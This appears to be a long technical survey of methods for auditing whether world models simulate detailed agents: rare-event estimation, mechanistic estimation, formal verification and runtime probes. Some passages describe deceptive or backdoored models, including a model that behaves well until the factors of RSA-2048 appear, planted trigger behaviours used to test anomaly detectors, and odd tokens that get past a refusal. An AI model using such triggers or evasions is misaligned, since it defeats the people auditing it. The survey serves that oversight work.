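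Parulekar and Liu replaced the measure with one that can handle zeros. When the new measure penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest words, so it did best when the measure penalized underestimates much more heavily. An auditor who is mainly worried about missing something might therefore prefer QLD, even though it is less accurate. Neither method is precise, and across all the methods the spread of errors from word to word ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. The reference values are also rough for the rarest words, because 4.3 billion runs contain only about four cases of a one-in-a-billion event.

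Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certification. Their method can reach activations that no actual text would produce, and nobody has tested it on models with more than four layers.

Splitting is harder than importance sampling to adapt to detailed agents, because it needs a score that rises gradually as the event gets closer. An auditor could try using the strength of a probe's signal as the score. But a query might bring in the negotiator's beliefs, goals and options all at once, with no intermediate stages for splitting to use. The relevant computation may also finish in the middle of the network and leave only its result in the final activations. The auditor would then have to apply splitting to earlier layers, where the activations may be harder to model.

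### Extrapolating from the most suggestive queries

Another approach relies on differences in how likely queries are to produce an event. A thousand test queries might yield no case of it, though a few may have been much more likely to produce it than the rest. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability p(q) that each query produces the event, and use the highest values to forecast how high p(q) would get in a much larger set of queries.

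Jones and colleagues extrapolate with a method based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. They convert each probability p(q) to a score, −ln(−ln p(q)). For the highest scores, they assume that the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score decreases linearly with that score. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher ones.

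Suppose, for example, that the top 1% of queries each produce the event with a probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and the top 0.1% with a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. Each tenfold reduction in the fraction of queries adds the same amount to the score, which here halves the exponent. The top 0.01% should then start at 10⁻² and the top 0.001% at 10⁻¹. A developer who tested 1,000 queries and found none with a probability above about 1 in 10,000 could infer that 100,000 queries will probably include one that produces the event a tenth of the time.

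In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues forecast how likely Claude models from 2024 were to give specific harmful information about 19 dangerous substances. Forecasts from 900 queries came within a factor of ten of the highest risk among 90,000 queries in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, some as small as 100 queries, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude and were too low 34% of the time. The forecasts were much closer for another kind of event, where a model given one of many instructions chose between two actions, one of which was, for example, power-seeking. For these events, forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 0.05.

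These forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest taking test queries from past traffic or a small trial release, but note that users may find new uses for a model and that attackers adapt. A new customer like the bargaining company would break the assumption.

The forecast can target detailed agents only if p(q) takes values between 0 and 1, as it can when a model chooses the words of its reasoning at random. If a model computes its answer the same way each time, p(q) is either 0 or 1, and a sample with no detections gives nothing to extrapolate. Even with random reasoning, measuring p(q) takes many runs and a very accurate detector. The example probe has too many false alarms to distinguish a p(q) of 10⁻⁸ from one of 10⁻⁵, and the forecast depends on such differences.

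### Calculating the probability from the weights

Importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the event, which is sometimes infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that scrambles its input into a 256-bit string using the hash function SHA-256. It would take far too long to find an input that produces a chosen string. But someone who knows how SHA-256 scrambles its input can treat the output as random and estimate the probability of that string as 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

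The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to do something similar for neural networks. *Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025) explains the idea with a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. Suppose each holds on one input in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, whereas observing a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

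Almost all of the saving comes from knowing that the conditions are independent. The working definition of a detailed agent also has three main parts (beliefs, goals and a comparison of options). If each part occurred on 1 in 100,000 queries and the parts were independent, a detailed agent would occur on 1 query in 10¹⁵. But training probably ties the parts to the same cues, because they are useful together. If they always occur together, the rate is 1 in 100,000, and multiplying gives an answer ten billion times too low. An auditor would have to find such connections in the network before trusting any product of probabilities.

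ARC's conjecture is that, with a good enough explanation of a network, one can always calculate its average output at least as well as one can estimate it by sampling. It calls this the matching sampling principle. Let M be a type of network, θ its weights, c a randomly chosen context and x the random part of the input. The principle says that for every M there is an estimation method G, and for every θ a short explanation π, such that

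E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

The right side is the error to expect from averaging 1/ε² random runs, and G may use only about as much computing time as those runs. The explanation π can be about as long as the list of weights, and it doesn't have to be understandable to people. The context is included to prevent cheating. If there were only one fixed question, π could simply contain the answer, but a short explanation can't contain the answers for every possible context.

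G must also be "mechanistic", meaning it must deduce its estimate from the structure of the network. ARC has no formal definition of this, but gives an example. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, and G then runs the network on 100 of its 2^n possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic method would give 100/2^n because it has found no reason why the other inputs should behave like those 100.

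The main argument for the principle is that a pattern too strong to be chance must have a cause in the network's structure, which an explanation can describe. This seems plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone can find the explanation with a reasonable amount of computation. ARC hopes to build it during training, using no more computation than the training itself. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers it very likely that good explanations exist, but less than 50% likely that finding them takes a practical amount of computation.

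The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights and applies a fixed function to each result. The weights were random, as they are before training, and the inputs were random numbers from a bell curve.

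Their method uses the weights to calculate how the mean and spread of the inputs change at each layer, without running the network on any input. It also tracks the correlations between neurons and, for more accuracy, higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the activations depart from a bell curve.

For a network n neurons wide and a mean squared error of ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the best version of the new method takes time proportional to n/ε², so its advantage grows with width. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial functions between the layers, and requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/n². In tests on networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when it had four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked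 the most cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The new method often took longer to run than sampling because its code is not optimised.

Wu and colleagues also tested the method on rare events by estimating how often an output would exceed 3, using as much computation as 5,695 random runs. With that much computation, random sampling is useless once the probability falls much below 1 in 5,695. The new method's relative error was still under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, or about 1 in 570,000, and it beat the other methods they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

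None of this yet covers trained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Alignment Research Center, 2026) explains that the method assumes the simplest departures from a bell curve matter most. Training can make a few specific higher-order departures important, and the method would leave them out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final layer is trained. Its public contest for better methods, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), also uses random networks. ARC's most ambitious goals include explaining trained models automatically, and Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching those goals before AI broadly surpasses people.

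If the method did extend to trained networks, it might suit detailed agents surprisingly well. A linear probe raises an alarm when a weighted sum of activations passes a threshold, and Wu and colleagues' rare event has the same mathematical form. An auditor could in principle calculate how often the probe would raise an alarm without ever finding a trigger query. But the calculation would need a mathematical description of the queries, and real queries are text that auditors know only from samples. It would also give the rate of alarms rather than of agents. More than nine in ten of the example probe's alarms would be false, so even an exact alarm rate couldn't support a limit of one in a billion without a far better detector.

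## Claims about every possible query

Even if the estimated rate of detailed agents is very low, a user who chooses the query may still be able to produce one. A developer who worries about such users therefore needs to show that no query in a stated set X makes the model simulate a detailed agent. If X is all text, this claim is false for any model general enough to follow written instructions, because the instructions can describe an agent.

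### A query can bring its own agent

In *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (2024), Qiu, Xu and colleagues constructed a single transformer with fixed weights and proved that it can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt. A computable function is anything a program could work out with enough time and memory, which includes the choices of any agent that a program can simulate.

The transformer is the same for every function, and the prompt depends only on the function, not on the input. The weights can't simply store all the functions, since there are infinitely many. The prompt can't simply list a function's answers either, since the function may have infinitely many inputs.

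The prompt is a program in a small language that Qiu and colleagues designed for a machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. Each instruction moves along a tape, writes a 0 or a 1, jumps to another instruction depending on whether the current symbol is a 0 or a 1, or halts. The transformer runs the program by writing a chain of thought that records each step, and it reconstructs the state of the tapes from this record. The scheme uses only 23 different tokens. A user could write a program that works out the negotiator's choice from her payoffs and beliefs, and the transformer would then instantiate her, although its weights contain nothing about bargaining.

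Qiu and colleagues chose this transformer's weights by hand, so the theorem doesn't cover trained models. Their proof also assumes exact arithmetic and a chain of thought of unlimited length.

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) found the same ability in an existing model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. They translated a very small universal computer, a machine that can run any program, into 2,027 rules. Each rule specifies which symbols to add to the end of a long string, given its first two symbols. With one fixed set of instructions, and always choosing the most probable word, the model applied every rule correctly.

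This result depends on an unusual loop around the model. The loop moves along the string and adds each of the model's answers to the end. This lets the string grow far beyond what the model can read at once, but it is extremely slow. When the string is 100 symbols long, moving the simulated machine one place to the right can take 980,400 calls to the model.

The loop also supplies a surprising amount of the computing power. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that a table listing the next symbol for each sequence of three preceding symbols can run any program inside a loop like this. Nobody would worry that such a table hides a strategist, so an auditor learns very little about how dangerous a model is from its ability to run any program.

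These results show that some transformer can run any agent, and that at least one trained model can do so in a suitable loop, but not that every trained model can. A narrow network such as the rainfall forecaster can't receive a program. But a general world model that follows written instructions can surely run at least a small agent, so an auditor can reject the unrestricted claim about such a model without testing it.

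### Charging the query for what it brings

Rejecting the claim on these grounds seems a little too strict. If a user types in a complete agent and asks the model to run it, the agent came from the user. Counting that agent as part of the model would also mean counting every agent that fits in a laptop's memory as part of the laptop.

One possible repair is to charge the query for what it brings. Let K(a) be the length, in bits, of the shortest complete description of an agent a, and let |q| be the length of a query that makes the model instantiate it. Anyone who has the model and the query can reproduce the agent, so together they must supply at least K(a) bits. The model's share is therefore at least about

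K(a) − |q|

This ignores a small allowance for locating the agent within the computation. It also treats the model's random choices as part of the query, because those choices can also supply details of the agent. Under this rule, a model contains an agent only if some query much shorter than the agent's own description, perhaps a tenth of its length, produces it.

Suppose a query of 2,000 bits, or about 120 tokens, produces an agent that takes a million bits to describe. The model must have supplied about 998,000 of those bits, so it contains the agent. If the only queries that produce the agent describe it in full, they are at least a million bits long. The formula then gives zero, and the agent's appearance is evidence only that the model can follow instructions.

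The rule gives sensible answers in simple cases. The negotiator's payoffs, her belief about the buyer and the method for comparing her options fit into a few hundred bits, and a query that states them all is at least that long, so under this rule the model doesn't contain her. It may well contain a head of state if it was trained on decades of that person's speeches, because a name and a short question could be enough to produce the person's aims and habits.

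*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar test to decide whether a language model has memorised a text. An earlier definition counted a text as memorised if any prompt could make the model produce it. That definition is far too broad, because a prompt can include the text and ask the model to repeat it. Schwarzschild and colleagues instead count a text as memorised if the shortest prompt that produces it is shorter than the text.

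The search for short prompts starts with five random tokens and uses the model's gradients to improve them. If it finds a prompt that works, it tries again with one token fewer. Otherwise, it adds five. On the Pythia family of language models, the search never found a prompt shorter than the target for random strings or for sentences from news articles published after training. For one Pythia model, it found shorter prompts for almost half of a set of famous quotations.

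The test also exposed models that only appeared to have forgotten something. A version of Llama 2 refused to give famous quotations when its instructions forbade them, but adding a few odd tokens to the request made it give one anyway. A world model instructed not to simulate anyone in detail might have the same weakness.

Applying the test to agents is harder. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe a grey area in which a prompt like "count from 1 to 1000" produces a long text that the model didn't need to memorise. K(a) avoids this problem in principle, because a long output can have a short description. But no general method can calculate K(a), and any description found gives only an upper limit on it. A search for short queries likewise gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest. An auditor who finds a 2,000-bit query therefore can't be sure that the agent needs a million bits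 to describe. If the search finds no short query, one may still exist.

It is also unclear what belongs in the agent's description. A million-bit description of a head of state would include much about language, economics and how people respond to threats, which the world model needs for other queries anyway. If all of this counts, the model contains almost anyone it can simulate, including a fictional seller described in two sentences of a query. If general knowledge doesn't count, somebody has to decide which knowledge is general.

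The rule also misses some agents that matter. Two years of the negotiator's emails might come to several million bits, which could be longer than a description of the strategist the model infers from them. If no shorter query produces the same strategist, then under the rule the model doesn't contain her, even though it inferred her aims from raw evidence alone. A developer who worries about simulated strategists would still want to know about this one. Counting the query's length is only a proposal, with no known test on a world model. It is better suited to asking what a developer has built into a model than what will run on it.

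It at least allows a claim about free text, for example that no query of up to 2,000 bits produces an agent of more than a million bits. But this claim covers about 2²⁰⁰⁰ queries, or 10⁶⁰², and still needs evidence.

### Trying every query, or looking for the worst one

A developer can also restrict the queries, as with the form that accepts only a junction and an hour. Ten thousand junctions and the 8,760 hours of one year give 87.6 million possible queries, which the example predictor could answer in nine days. If the model always computes its answers the same way and the detector makes no mistakes, running every query shows whether the claim is true.

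This is hopeless for free text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a length of 1,000 tokens, there are

100,000^1,000 = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰

possible queries. The example predictor answers fewer than 4 billion a year.

Adversarial search looks for bad cases without trying every query. An auditor could start with a random query, measure the strength of a probe's signal, and keep changing words to increase it, using gradients as in the search for short prompts. One confirmed case of a detailed agent refutes the claim about X, and other auditors can check the result by running the same query. This is often the way to show that a claim is false that takes the least effort.

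A search that finds no counterexample can't certify a claim about every possible query, because it may have missed one. An annual competition for software that verifies neural networks includes a set of problems in which the designers planted counterexamples that standard gradient-based search has difficulty finding (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

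Evan Hubinger's essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives a more extreme example, which it credits to Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes, and nobody has published its factors. A deceptive model could behave well until those factors appear in its input. The model can check a proposed pair with one multiplication, but an auditor has to factor the number to produce that input.

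There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce a model that simulates a detailed agent only when given a code like this. But a trigger query can still be hard to write. A model may need two years of authentic emails about a deal before it works through the negotiator's reasoning, and an auditor can't produce those emails if the deal hasn't happened yet.

### Proving a property for a whole region

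Formal verification tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region. The leading tools rely on bound propagation, which pushes whole ranges of values through a network instead of one value at a time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give an example that is small enough to work out by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can each be anything from −1 to 1. Two neurons compute

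y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂

and the output is z = y₁ + y₂. Suppose a detector raises an alarm if z is above 3, and we want to prove that this never happens.

The simplest method calculates a range for each neuron separately. Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2, so z must lie between −4 and 4. This range is correct, but it doesn't rule out an alarm. In fact z = 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. The calculated range is wider because the method ignores the connection between y₁ and y₂. They can't both equal 2, because x₁ would also have to be 2, and its maximum is 1.

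A better method writes each neuron as a formula in the original inputs. Here that gives z = 2x₁, which completes the proof. Most networks contain nonlinear functions such as ReLU, which no single linear formula matches exactly. The method encloses each of these functions between two straight lines, so the bounds remain valid but become looser.

Splitting the region can also help, even with a separate range for each neuron. If x₂ is between 0 and 1, then y₁ is at most 2 and y₂ is at most 1, so z is at most 3. If x₂ is between −1 and 0, then y₁ is at most 1 and y₂ is at most 2, so z is again at most 3.

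If the software is correct, bound propagation never certifies a property that fails, but it often returns "unknown" because its bounds are too loose. Tools that keep splitting the region can eventually reach a definite answer, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially. Halving the range of each of 30 inputs produces about a billion pieces.

The problem gets worse with depth, because each layer starts from the previous layer's loose bounds. In networks with layers 256 neurons wide, Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a version of the better method that fell back on separate ranges for some neurons. The fallback moved the final bounds by about 4 to 6 in a network with four such layers, and by 750 to 792 in one with six.

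### The scale of current proofs

Eight teams entered the 2025 verification competition, which had 25 sets of problems [Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*]. Eleven teams entered in 2026. The table lists some of the problems they attempted that year, as Ladner and colleagues describe them.

| Task | Network | Inputs that a proof has to cover |
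|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 neurons | Ranges of five measurements |
| Control of simple physical systems | Controller and system combined in one network | Every allowed state, in two to six dimensions |
| Screening of text | One hidden layer of 128 neurons | A box around paraphrases of one sentence, in 30 dimensions |
| Image recognition with a transformer | Two or three layers | Changes of up to 1/255 in the pixels of one image |
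| Image recognition with VGGNet-16 | 138 million weights | Changes to anything from one pixel to the whole of one image |

The entrants didn't necessarily solve every problem of each kind. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, produced 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples in the main part of the competition. Verification can be slow even for networks trained to make proofs easier. The developers of one set of problems tried to verify 60,000 properties of six such image classifiers, and 2,994 attempts were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

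Verification tools make mistakes. The competition organisers counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winner and 94 for the program in fourth place. An auditor shouldn't treat a "verified" result from one program as final. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

Proofs about language models are much more limited. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends findings about single inputs to small neighbourhoods around them, in models up to the size of GPT-2 (124 million weights). *BlockCert* (2025) examines TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights) one block of layers at a time and combines the blocks' errors using a computer-checked theorem. But some of the error estimates come from a sample of inputs, and the paper explicitly makes no formal guarantee for all possible inputs.

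The theorem in *BlockCert* helps explain why large networks are difficult. If no block magnifies differences in its input, the total error is at most the sum of the blocks' errors. But if every block could double a difference, an error in the first of 20 blocks could grow by a factor of 2¹⁹, or more than 500,000, and the resulting bound would be valid but too loose to be useful.

A proof about a neighbourhood doesn't cover most of X. It might show that no small change to the numbers representing "Will it rain tomorrow?" produces a detailed agent, but the question about the negotiator lies far outside that neighbourhood, as do most other queries. Proofs around a million different queries would still cover almost none of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible queries.

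### Checking more states than queries can reach

A verifier can check all permitted queries together by dividing the network at some layer and studying the activations there. Let R be the set of activations that permitted queries can produce at that layer, and let S be a set that contains R and has a simple description, such as a range for every neuron. If nothing in S makes the later layers instantiate a detailed agent, then no permitted query does either. The earlier layers need a separate check.

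This is safe, but it can cause false alarms. In the two-neuron example, the values of y₁ and y₂ that inputs can produce form a diamond that fills half of the square where both are between −2 and 2. At the corner where both values are 2, z is 4 and the alarm goes off, although no input can produce that state. In a layer with thousands of neurons, the reachable states are likely to fill a far smaller share of the corresponding box.

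Hubinger's essay discusses a related idea of Christiano's for finding a model's worst behaviour during training. The adversary can describe a kind of input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of producing an actual one. Someone with access to the model's internal workings can then assess how the model would behave. Christiano calls such a description a pseudo-input.

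Christiano sets two conditions for this approach to work. It should still be fairly easy for a model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and if the model behaves unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary should be able to find such a pseudo-input easily. Allowing more descriptions helps the adversary but makes the model's task harder. At the extreme, a description such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" specifies the bad behaviour itself, so no model could pass.

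For a world model, "a query that makes the model simulate a strategist" would be an unfair test in the same way. "A query about a takeover that includes the bidder's private emails" would be a reasonable test, but someone would still have to work out the model's response without seeing those emails.

Hubinger also suggests weighting each described situation by how likely it is to arise in use. If the takeover query has a 1 in a million chance of arising, and the model would instantiate a detailed agent in response half the time, the situation contributes 1 in 2 million to the overall risk. This gives far-fetched cases less weight, but it replaces a claim about every query with a claim about probabilities, and a user who can choose the query may choose a far-fetched one.

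*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a training method that changes a model's activations directly to bring out hidden failures, without needing an input that triggers them. An auditor could search for detailed agents in the same way, which would avoid the difficulty of searching through words. However, this search can also miss agents, and any agent it found might depend on activations that no query can produce.

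The set S must include every reachable state, or the proof fails. If an auditor records the activations for 10,000 random queries to the example predictor and draws a box around them, the sample will probably include no trigger query, so the box may exclude the states that trigger queries produce. Bound propagation from the input can produce a box that is certain to include every reachable state, but in a deep network the box will probably be so large that some point inside it sets off the alarm.

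For the junction form, for example, S has to include the state for every junction query and exclude every state in which the later layers would simulate a negotiator. A simple box might not do both. Running all 87.6 million queries would be less elegant but would avoid the problem.

### What the theory rules out

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function the program computes has a given property, unless every computable function has that property or none does. The theorem doesn't apply directly to verifying whether a program contains a detailed agent, because that depends on how the program computes its answer as well as on the answer itself. But a similar argument shows that no algorithm can decide this for every program either.

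A program could search for whole numbers that solve a given polynomial equation and simulate the negotiator only when it finds a solution. An algorithm that could always tell whether such a program ever simulates her could also tell whether the equation has a solution. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do that for every equation.

Both arguments depend on programs that may run forever. A fixed network with limited numerical precision and limits on the length of its queries and answers can run in only finitely many ways. Someone could in principle try them all, even with 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ queries, so the problem is decidable. If the surrounding software gives the model unlimited memory and keeps feeding its output back to it, as in the loop that Schuurmans and colleagues use, the problem can become undecidable again. A developer who wants to make a claim about every query should therefore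 limit how long the whole system may run.

For a fixed network, the difficulty is the time that verification takes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin cite a 2017 proof that verifying networks with ReLU functions is NP-complete. The proof relies on 3-SAT, a problem that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list. One clause might be "a or b or not c". If 1 means true and 0 means false, a neuron that computes

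ReLU(c − a − b)

outputs 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. A network can have one such neuron for each clause and add up their outputs. The total is 0 for some choice of values exactly when all the clauses can hold together. Some extra neurons rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Ladner and colleagues describe 100 competition problems built in much this way, with up to 100 variables, to catch verifiers that give wrong answers.

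A method that could verify every such network quickly would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, which would mean that P equals NP, still an open question. But NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, and the thousands of results in the competition show that verification is manageable for many networks. A developer may be able to make a world model easier to verify by training it with verification in mind.

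Until recently, researchers could draw a stronger conclusion by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve the hardest 3-SAT problems grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis with a new algorithm. Aaronson (2026) gives its running time as roughly exp(n/√log n), which grows more slowly than any exponential in n.

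Arguments that relied on the hypothesis to show that verification must take exponential time have lost their support. The proof of NP-hardness didn't assume the hypothesis, so it is unaffected. The refutation doesn't give auditors a practical verifier. The algorithm divides the exponent by √log n, which is only about 3.7 for a million variables, so the exponent falls from a million to about 270,000, ignoring constant factors. Using the algorithm on a network would also require translating the network into a 3-SAT problem, which could add so many variables that the speedup disappears.

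### What would the verifier check?

Even a verifier that could handle a network of any size would need an exact statement of the property to prove. For the aircraft networks, engineers can write this statement using ranges of numbers. Each network takes five measurements, produces five scores, and recommends the manoeuvre with the lowest score. A safety property might specify that when the measurements are within certain ranges, a particular manoeuvre must not have the lowest score. Other engineers can read this and judge whether it captures what they want.

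"Detailed agent" has no agreed formal specification. To check the working definition, a verifier would need a rule for deciding which activations amount to a belief, and the rule would have to cover every way the network might represent one. Nobody has such a rule for a large language model.

The causal part of the definition is easier to express, because it compares the model's answers to two queries that differ only in the payoffs. The format the competition introduced in 2026 can describe properties that involve running the same network more than once. A developer could therefore ask a verifier to prove that changing the negotiator's payoffs never changes the forecast. But a useful model of bargaining should fail this test, and so would a large table of thresholds with no detailed agent in it.

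A developer might substitute a linear probe for the definition, since verifiers can work with the inequality that triggers its alarm. The example probe gives some false alarms on ordinary queries, so a proof that it never raises an alarm would fail for almost any broad set X. The developer could make the proof succeed by raising the threshold until no query in X reaches it, but the probe already misses some detailed agents and would then probably miss more. The certificate would cover every query in X, but the model could still instantiate any agent whose signal stayed below the new threshold.

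## Checking each query during use

A developer who can't show that every query in X can be answered without simulating a detailed agent can have the system check each query as the model answers it. The developer then doesn't have to rule out trigger queries, only to show that the detector catches a detailed agent when the model simulates one and that the surrounding software then withholds the answer.

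Suppose the software always works and the detector catches at least a fraction s of instantiations on every query. The probability that an answer made with a detailed agent reaches the user is then at most

(1 − s) × p(q)

With s = 0.99, a user who has found a query that always triggers an agent gets an answer past the detector about once in 100 attempts. This is much weaker than p(q) = 0, since the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63% if the misses are independent. If 99% is only the detector's average over many queries, the user could succeed every time by finding one query that it always misses.

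Unlike an audit, the check runs on the buyer's actual question, so nobody has to predict that question or search for it.

### From activations to an alarm

The cheapest checks use activation probes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks among the queries to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest version works like this:

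1. While the model processes the query, record the activations at one layer. This gives a list of numbers xⱼ for each of the n tokens.
2. Multiply each list by the probe's learned weights w and average the results, so that the score is (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ.
3. Compare the score with a threshold.
4. If the score is higher, run a safeguard instead of simply continuing with the answer.

For a world model, the safeguard could be to abstain or to return the coarse answer of 0.3.

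Probes read activations that the model computes anyway, so Kramár and colleagues could run theirs for less than one ten-thousandth of the cost of asking a language model to judge each query. Google has since deployed such probes. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) found that saving one layer's activations slowed a model with 7 billion weights by less than 0.1%. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) varied the model's numerical precision and the number of queries it processed together, and only 0.076% of the probes' verdicts on prompts changed.

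A check can also follow a long answer as it grows. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, give each step of an answer a safety score and stop at the first step that scores below a threshold. They set the threshold using answers already known to be safe or unsafe. If it would raise k false alarms on n safe answers, it is acceptable when

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

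where ε is the false alarm rate that the developer will tolerate. With 9,999 safe answers and a limit of 1 in 1,000, the threshold may raise nine false alarms. The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of test answers, and only if later queries come from the same source. The software also has to hold back the whole answer until the final step passes, or the buyer may already have read half of it.

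### What a detector could look for

Nobody is known to have built a detector for detailed agents, but researchers have built some possible parts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which Zhu and colleagues trained probes on two small language models as the models processed stories about characters with mistaken beliefs. The probes could separately detect what a character believed and what was true. A similar probe might detect a world model's representation of the negotiator's belief that the buyer is desperate, even though the buyer's emails show that he isn't. Bortoletto and colleagues later found that such representations of other people's beliefs shift when the wording changes in ways that shouldn't matter.

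The working definition includes more than beliefs, and for the other parts it matters when a probe reads the activations. In the grid experiment by Arghal and colleagues, the model's activations held more of the map and longer plans before it reasoned in words than afterwards, when they mostly reflected the next move. A probe that read only the last activations before the answer might therefore miss the comparison of options that led to it.

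Another approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, flags an answer if the model seems to have produced it through an unusual internal process, even if the answer looks normal. It needs no examples of detailed agents, but it does need a trusted set of queries on which the model is known to work normally. It measures how much the model's computation on a new query differs from its computation on the trusted ones.

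Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tested many versions of this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025). They trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The detectors learned from easy Alice questions and then had to pick out Bob questions among harder ones.

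The detectors were scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average across detectors was 0.93 for addition but 0.53 for judging whether a text was positive or negative. No detector worked well on every model and task. Detection was mostly easier in an earlier version of the test that used only the names Alice and Bob, probably because the detectors responded to Alice's name. A detector for simulated negotiators could similarly respond to the vocabulary of bargaining.

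Newer results are much better, at least for planted behaviours. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that makes many slightly altered copies of a model and records how well each copy predicts the original model's answer. If the answer depends on the same mechanisms as a set of trusted examples, the copies' loss on it should rise and fall with their loss on those examples. In one test, a model gave a hostile reply whenever a user's biography implied they were a software engineer. The method reached an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.55 for a standard measure of distance between activations.

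The trusted set would be fairly easy to collect for the example predictor, since 10,000 random queries contain a trigger query only about a tenth of the time. It is less clear that a detailed agent would look anomalous. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that their method works because a hidden behaviour tends to use weights that ordinary answers don't depend on. But the model may predict the negotiator's choice with the same multiplications and comparisons it uses to compare two alloys. The method could then miss her simulation and flag a harmless question about an obscure alloy.

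### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose the example predictor has a detector that catches 99% of instantiations and raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 ordinary queries. This is a better detector than the probe in the example claim. Of the 100 instantiations a day, it catches about 99 and misses one. It also flags about 10,000 of the nearly 10 million ordinary queries. If r is the rate of trigger queries, s the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

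sr / (sr + f(1 − r)) = 0.0000099 / (0.0000099 + 0.00099999) ≈ 1%

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more agents go undetected. The size of the trade-off depends on how the scores are distributed. The table assumes that the scores for ordinary and trigger queries follow bell curves of equal width.

| False alarm rate | Agents caught per day | Agents missed per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
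|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 1 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96 | 4 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 88 | 12 | 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 1 million | 75 | 25 | 10 | 88% |

Whether it is good enough for only 1% of alarms to be correct depends on what the system does after an alarm. If it gives a coarse answer instead of a detailed one, 10,000 alarms a day affect only one query in 1,000, which a developer might accept. Having people investigate all those alarms to find 99 agents would be far more expensive.

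The false alarms probably wouldn't be spread evenly, either. In the earlier example, every trigger query is an unusual offer. A crude filter that flagged all 10,000 unusual offers a day would catch all 100 agents with 9,900 false alarms. That is slightly better than the detector's performance at a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, and the filter needs no access to activations. A developer should therefore compare any detector with a simple topic filter.

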